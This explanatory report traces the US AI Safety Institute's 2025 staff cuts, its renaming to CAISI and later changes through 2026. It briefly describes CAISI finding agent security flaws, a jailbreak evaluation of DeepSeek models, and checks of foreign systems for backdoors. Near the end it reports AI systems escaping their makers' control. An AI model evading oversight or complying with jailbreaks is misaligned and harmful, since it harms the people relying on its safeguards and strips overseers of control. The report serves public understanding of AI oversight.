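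The effect of industry support is harder to assess. Companies and trade groups had asked Congress in 2024 to make the institute permanent, so the administration knew that some businesses supported the institute. But the industry letters described in Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) came too late to affect the March 3 firings. The Telecommunications Industry Association and several cybersecurity groups wrote to Lutnick on March 6. Another coalition, which included tech trade associations, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, wrote to him on March 10.

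Days before March 3, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, found that the government's personnel office lacked the authority to order other agencies to fire their workers. The ruling named several agencies but not the Commerce Department, which went ahead with its firings. One dismissed employee told the news site GovExec, "NIST apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it."

On March 13, James Bredar, a judge in Maryland, ordered 18 agencies, this time including Commerce, to temporarily reinstate their fired probationary workers. He found that the government had carried out mass layoffs but called them dismissals for poor performance, and so should have followed the layoff procedure, according to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements* (2025). AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) confirmed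 that the order covered NIST.

Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reported that Commerce complied by reinstating people on administrative leave, so they did not return to work. The relief lasted less than a month. The Supreme Court lifted a California reinstatement order on April 8, and an appeals court lifted the Maryland one the next day. Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal workers* (2025) reported that both courts held that the groups or states that had sued lacked standing (the right to bring the case), and that neither court decided whether the firings were legal.

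Commerce's acting general counsel then told reinstated workers at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), also part of the department, that their dismissals were back in effect as of the original date, Douglas and Volcovici reported for Reuters. The people dismissed from NIST were probably treated the same way. In September, Alsup ruled that the personnel office had exceeded its authority, but he did not order agencies to reinstate anyone. He required the government to tell the workers that it had not fired them for poor performance or misconduct, according to EPI, a think tank that tracks federal labor policy.

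### Was the institute a target?

When the plan became public in February, Axios wrote that it was "yet to be seen" whether the administration was targeting the institute's work or just the people easiest to fire. Evidence from the following weeks suggests it was firing the people who were easiest to fire. The 18 agencies in the Maryland case had dismissed 24,813 probationary workers, most of whom had nothing to do with AI. Commerce told the court it had reinstated 791 people, according to SAN's *Court order reinstates NOAA workers as Trump officials halt federal workforce cuts*, and NOAA alone had dismissed about 650. The reported list at NIST also covered all probationary employees, whatever they worked on.

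If the department had wanted to empty the institute, March 3 was also a good opportunity. The institute's director had gone, most of its staff had little job protection, and Vance had just said publicly that the administration was not interested in talking about AI safety, but the department dismissed other people instead. Axios' sources said that in late February the institute was still working on the national security risks of advanced models and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments.

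The main evidence that the institute was deliberately targeted is Vance's speech and the canceled trips. Both show that the White House did not want the institute representing the United States abroad, or at least did not think it mattered, but neither shows that anyone wanted to fire its staff.

The threat of being fired may have led some staff to leave on their own. The institute's researchers could earn more in industry, and for about two weeks they had reason to think they were about to lose their jobs. It is not known how many left, because neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have published the institute's headcount before and after that period.

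## What did the June 2025 renaming change?

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of duties. It remained part of NIST and the industry's main government contact, with the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick left out two subjects Biden had assigned to it, dangerous autonomous behavior and harm to civil rights, and added work on foreign AI systems and foreign regulation. CAISI continued to test models, but by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director.

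### Lutnick's preference for "standards"

At his Senate confirmation hearing on January 29, Lutnick had been asked by John Thune, the Senate majority leader, how he would approach AI regulation. Lutnick proposed copying the department's work on cybersecurity, which he called "the gold standard of the world". He said the department would issue standards and practices that helped American companies to win, according to Thune's *Thune Supports Howard Lutnick at Secretary of Commerce Confirmation Hearing* (2025). He also praised NIST's scientists and wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, according to Nextgov's *Trump's Commerce pick backs light-touch regulation in emerging tech policy* (2025).

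Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, was much harsher. He said the institute had "politicized AI standards" and copied the worst of European regulation, "like requiring climate change assessments". The institute had no power to require such assessments. Cruz asked Lutnick to return NIST to the science of measurement and keep social policy out of its AI guidance, and Lutnick said yes.

Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then asked Lutnick whether he would help write a version of the institute that Congress could pass. He offered to work with her on American AI standards. "I think it is standards, not safety," he said, though he added that the two "may end up with the exact same concept". The exchange is in the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025).

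Cantwell asked again in writing whether Lutnick would support NIST's work on standards and on tests of "AI reliability and safety". In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), he promised American leadership on standards and cooperation on a bill, but did not mention testing. He clearly disliked the word "safety", but it was less clear whether he objected to any of the institute's work.

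### What the companies asked for

In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy their suggestions for Trump's AI action plan. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with public testing agreements, both wanted the institute to survive but wanted different things from it.

OpenAI (2025) opened its March 13 submission by quoting Trump's January order on American dominance in AI. The company suggested "reimagining" the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government, in a passage quoted in Paulo Carvão's *From Safety to Secure Innovation*. In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a trade in which companies would volunteer their models for review and the government could give them "liability protections" in return, including exemption from state rules.

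Anthropic (2025) had sent its submission a week earlier. According to a reader's summary, *Anthropic's recommendations to OSTP*, the company asked the government to preserve the institute within the Commerce Department and to have NIST develop national security tests with AI developers. It also wanted the government to require testing before release once models reached "ASL-3", a level of danger at which Anthropic's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, was offering voluntary tests in exchange for legal protection.

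Lutnick granted neither company's main request. His June statement included no protection from lawsuits or state laws, and no mandatory tests. The "front door" was not really new, since Biden had already made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers.

### The new duties

On May 29, Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of the sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Lutnick announced a name without "safety". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word only in the institute's old name.

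The table compares Lutnick's statement with the duties that Biden gave the institute in the 2024 security memorandum, published by the White House (2024).

| Subject | 2024 memorandum | June 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with AI companies | Main government contact | Main government contact |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Unclassified tests, including before release | Unclassified tests, timing not mentioned |
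| Dangerous autonomous behavior | Tests | Not mentioned |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | Tests where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Advice for developers | Safety, security and trustworthiness | Security |
| Reports to the president | At least once a year | Not mentioned |
| Rival countries' AI | No specific duty | Compare abilities, look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Foreign regulation | No specific duty | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" rules |

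The renaming left the core of the testing program in place. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, as the institute had done, and with companies that evaluate models. It would still work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Lutnick did not mention testing models before release, but he did not cancel the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for it.

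The omission of autonomous behavior is more significant. Biden had wanted to know whether a model could carry out malicious actions by itself, or automate the development of other models that could. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" allowed for other subjects, but "demonstrable" gave priority to dangers that testers could already show over those that might come with more capable models. Lutnick did ask CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the AI systems of foreign adversaries, while under Biden's memorandum the institute was supposed to look for it in American models too.

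Lutnick's omission of discrimination and privacy from CAISI's duties was less surprising, because in March NIST had already dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in its research partners. But at the January hearing, Senator Edward Markey had asked Lutnick whether he would work to prevent discriminatory algorithms, and he had replied, "It makes sense."

CAISI's advice to companies would also cover less. Biden had asked for guidance on weapons and hacking, on social harms such as the use of AI to harass or impersonate people, and on how developers could check that their safeguards worked. Lutnick asked for guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems" and for help with voluntary industry standards. CAISI could still study safeguards as a security problem, but harassment would be harder to include.

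His additions were mostly about competition with China, though the statement does not name any country. CAISI was to assess the abilities of American and rival systems, how widely people were adopting foreign AI, and who was ahead. It was also to check rivals' systems for backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone bypass a system's protections or trigger behavior its users do not expect. This technical work suited an office of model testers. A company considering a cheap foreign model might well want to know whether it was safe.

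Lutnick now wanted the institute to protect American companies from foreign rules and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The institute had been the first chair of an international network of similar offices, whose members included the European Union. These goals could make cooperation harder, because other governments would have more reason to wonder whether CAISI's technical advice served American companies.

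Lutnick's statement did not legally replace the memorandum, so for another year the office still formally had the duties he had left out. But its staff worked for Lutnick, who had told them what he wanted.

### Had the institute limited anyone?

Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." He gave no example of a company the institute had censored or a product it had held back.

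The claim is wrong about the institute, which had no regulatory power and whose guidance on misuse was only a voluntary draft. The closest thing to a regulation in Biden's AI program was an unfinished reporting rule for large models, which belonged to the Bureau of Industry and Security. As for censorship, Biden's memorandum listed freedom of expression among the rights that the government's tests should consider, where appropriate.

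A weaker version of the complaint makes more sense, since customers can press a company to follow even voluntary guidance. Cruz worried that NIST could bring social policy into AI this way, and Lutnick may have had the same concern. But the companies with the most to lose from such pressure did not ask Lutnick to close the institute. OpenAI wanted the institute to have a larger role, and had endorsed the 2024 House bill to make it permanent.

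Lutnick's statement is also hard to reconcile with his own plans. In January he had described the department's cybersecurity standards as a model for AI, and in June he told CAISI to help industry write more standards. Carvão found the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick freed innovators from one set of standards while promising that their systems would remain secure under another.

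### Three readings of the new name

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned to save the institute, welcomed the announcement. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson thought the work on security flaws and model testing showed that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". He said Congress now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

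Carson's reading fits the duties the office kept but leaves out the ones it lost. His group also had a reason to be generous, because it wanted Congress to fund the office, and Republican lawmakers would find that easier if the office looked like a Trump administration project. MacKenzie's announcement noted that NIST's work on frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term.

Carson had said something similar in February, when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute just after the Paris summit. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. The British name kept a word close to "safety", while the words Lutnick chose could describe almost any technology office. Both governments moved toward national security and away from social harms, so Lutnick's change was not unique to the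 Trump administration.

Carvão, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and former IBM executive, cautiously welcomed the announcement at first. The day after, he called CAISI "well-positioned" to develop standards with industry and urged Congress to make it permanent. But he distinguished security, which covers technical and operational problems, from safety, which can also include a system's effects on society, and he wondered whether security would be enough.

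A month later he was much more critical. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that the change "codifies governing intent". They wrote that the old institute stood for reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public, while CAISI stood for "accelerationism", which puts innovation, speed and competitiveness first. They feared that long-term safety research would suffer, and asked for openness about how CAISI set its standards and for a role for academics and the public.

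Their evidence on the public's wishes came from 10,068 comments submitted for the AI action plan. About 41 percent of submissions from big technology companies supported accelerationism, while close to 94 percent of those from civil society groups stressed the public interest, responsible AI or safety. However, people who choose to comment on a government plan are not a representative sample of the public. The comments were also about AI policy in general and were submitted before Lutnick announced the renaming.

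Carvão and colleagues are right that the priorities changed, and the missing duties are the best evidence. They overstate the case when they describe OpenAI's "front door" as "speed over scrutiny", because OpenAI proposed it partly as a place where companies would submit their models for review. The worry about accountability applies more strongly to the legal protections that Lehane wanted in exchange, which Lutnick did not grant.

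The administration saw the change as a way to make better use of an existing group of experts. According to the June statement, AI could strengthen the economy and national security, and the department would use its "vast scientific and industrial expertise" to understand American and foreign AI systems and find threats in them. This argument for testing is close to Biden's. The two administrations disagreed mainly over which risks deserved the office's time and whether it should also promote American companies' interests abroad.

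### CAISI's record after the renaming

The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025, was the first test of these readings. It gave CAISI a leading role in testing frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. CAISI was also to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, and NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its Risk Management Framework. Cruz had complained about two of those three subjects in January.

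In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's emphasis on "strengthening safety testing and security coordination," although the company had asked for compulsory tests and the plan called for voluntary ones. Anthropic said that many of the recommendations matched its March submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and standards that would make AI developers more open about their work.

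CAISI soon took on new work and also continued to look for security flaws in AI systems, as the institute had done under Biden. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

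On September 30, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. That comparison is useful to a company choosing between them. But Lutnick, who oversaw CAISI, had not been neutral about DeepSeek. At his January hearing, he had said of its makers, "They stole things, they broke in", so readers abroad could reasonably want someone else to repeat the tests.

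These results partly support both Carson and Carvão. Testing continued, and a rival country's AI received the public scrutiny that Lutnick had asked for. In 2026, however, the office had troubles that neither Carson nor Carvão had predicted.

Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the administration hired another man as director in April 2026, before Chris Fall's brief time in the job, and fired him within days. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

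By then the office had its third name in less than eighteen months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name did not limit the office to studying machines more capable than people.

The center's regular budget stayed at $10 million a year, the amount Congress had provided for the institute in 2024, even though Lutnick had given the office several new subjects to study and models had become far more capable. The UK institute had about eight times as much. Before the renaming, Axios had written that funding would be a better sign than the name of how much the administration cared about the work. By that measure, the work had not become a priority. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers for more money and support for the center.

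The center had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. This was a bigger loss to the public than the change of name because outsiders could no longer see what the center had tested or found, though it could still warn a company privately about a dangerous flaw. Carvão and his colleagues had asked for more openness in 2025. Lutnick's statement neither promised this nor ordered the center to stop publishing, and the reports stopped more than a year after he made it.

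Two former government officials also told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the White House might change or hold back findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more influence, and perhaps more money.

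Biden had already ordered the institute to send the president a yearly summary of its tests, including whether developers needed to fix anything and whether the fixes had worked. Those reports had a fixed list of contents, and the institute was also publishing results at the time. The 2026 arrangement for reporting to the White House was informal and began after publication had stopped, so outsiders had little chance of noticing if someone altered a finding.

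The center's silence was more awkward because autonomous behavior, which Lutnick had left off CAISI's list of duties in June 2025, had become one of the main public worries about AI. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of November 8, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.
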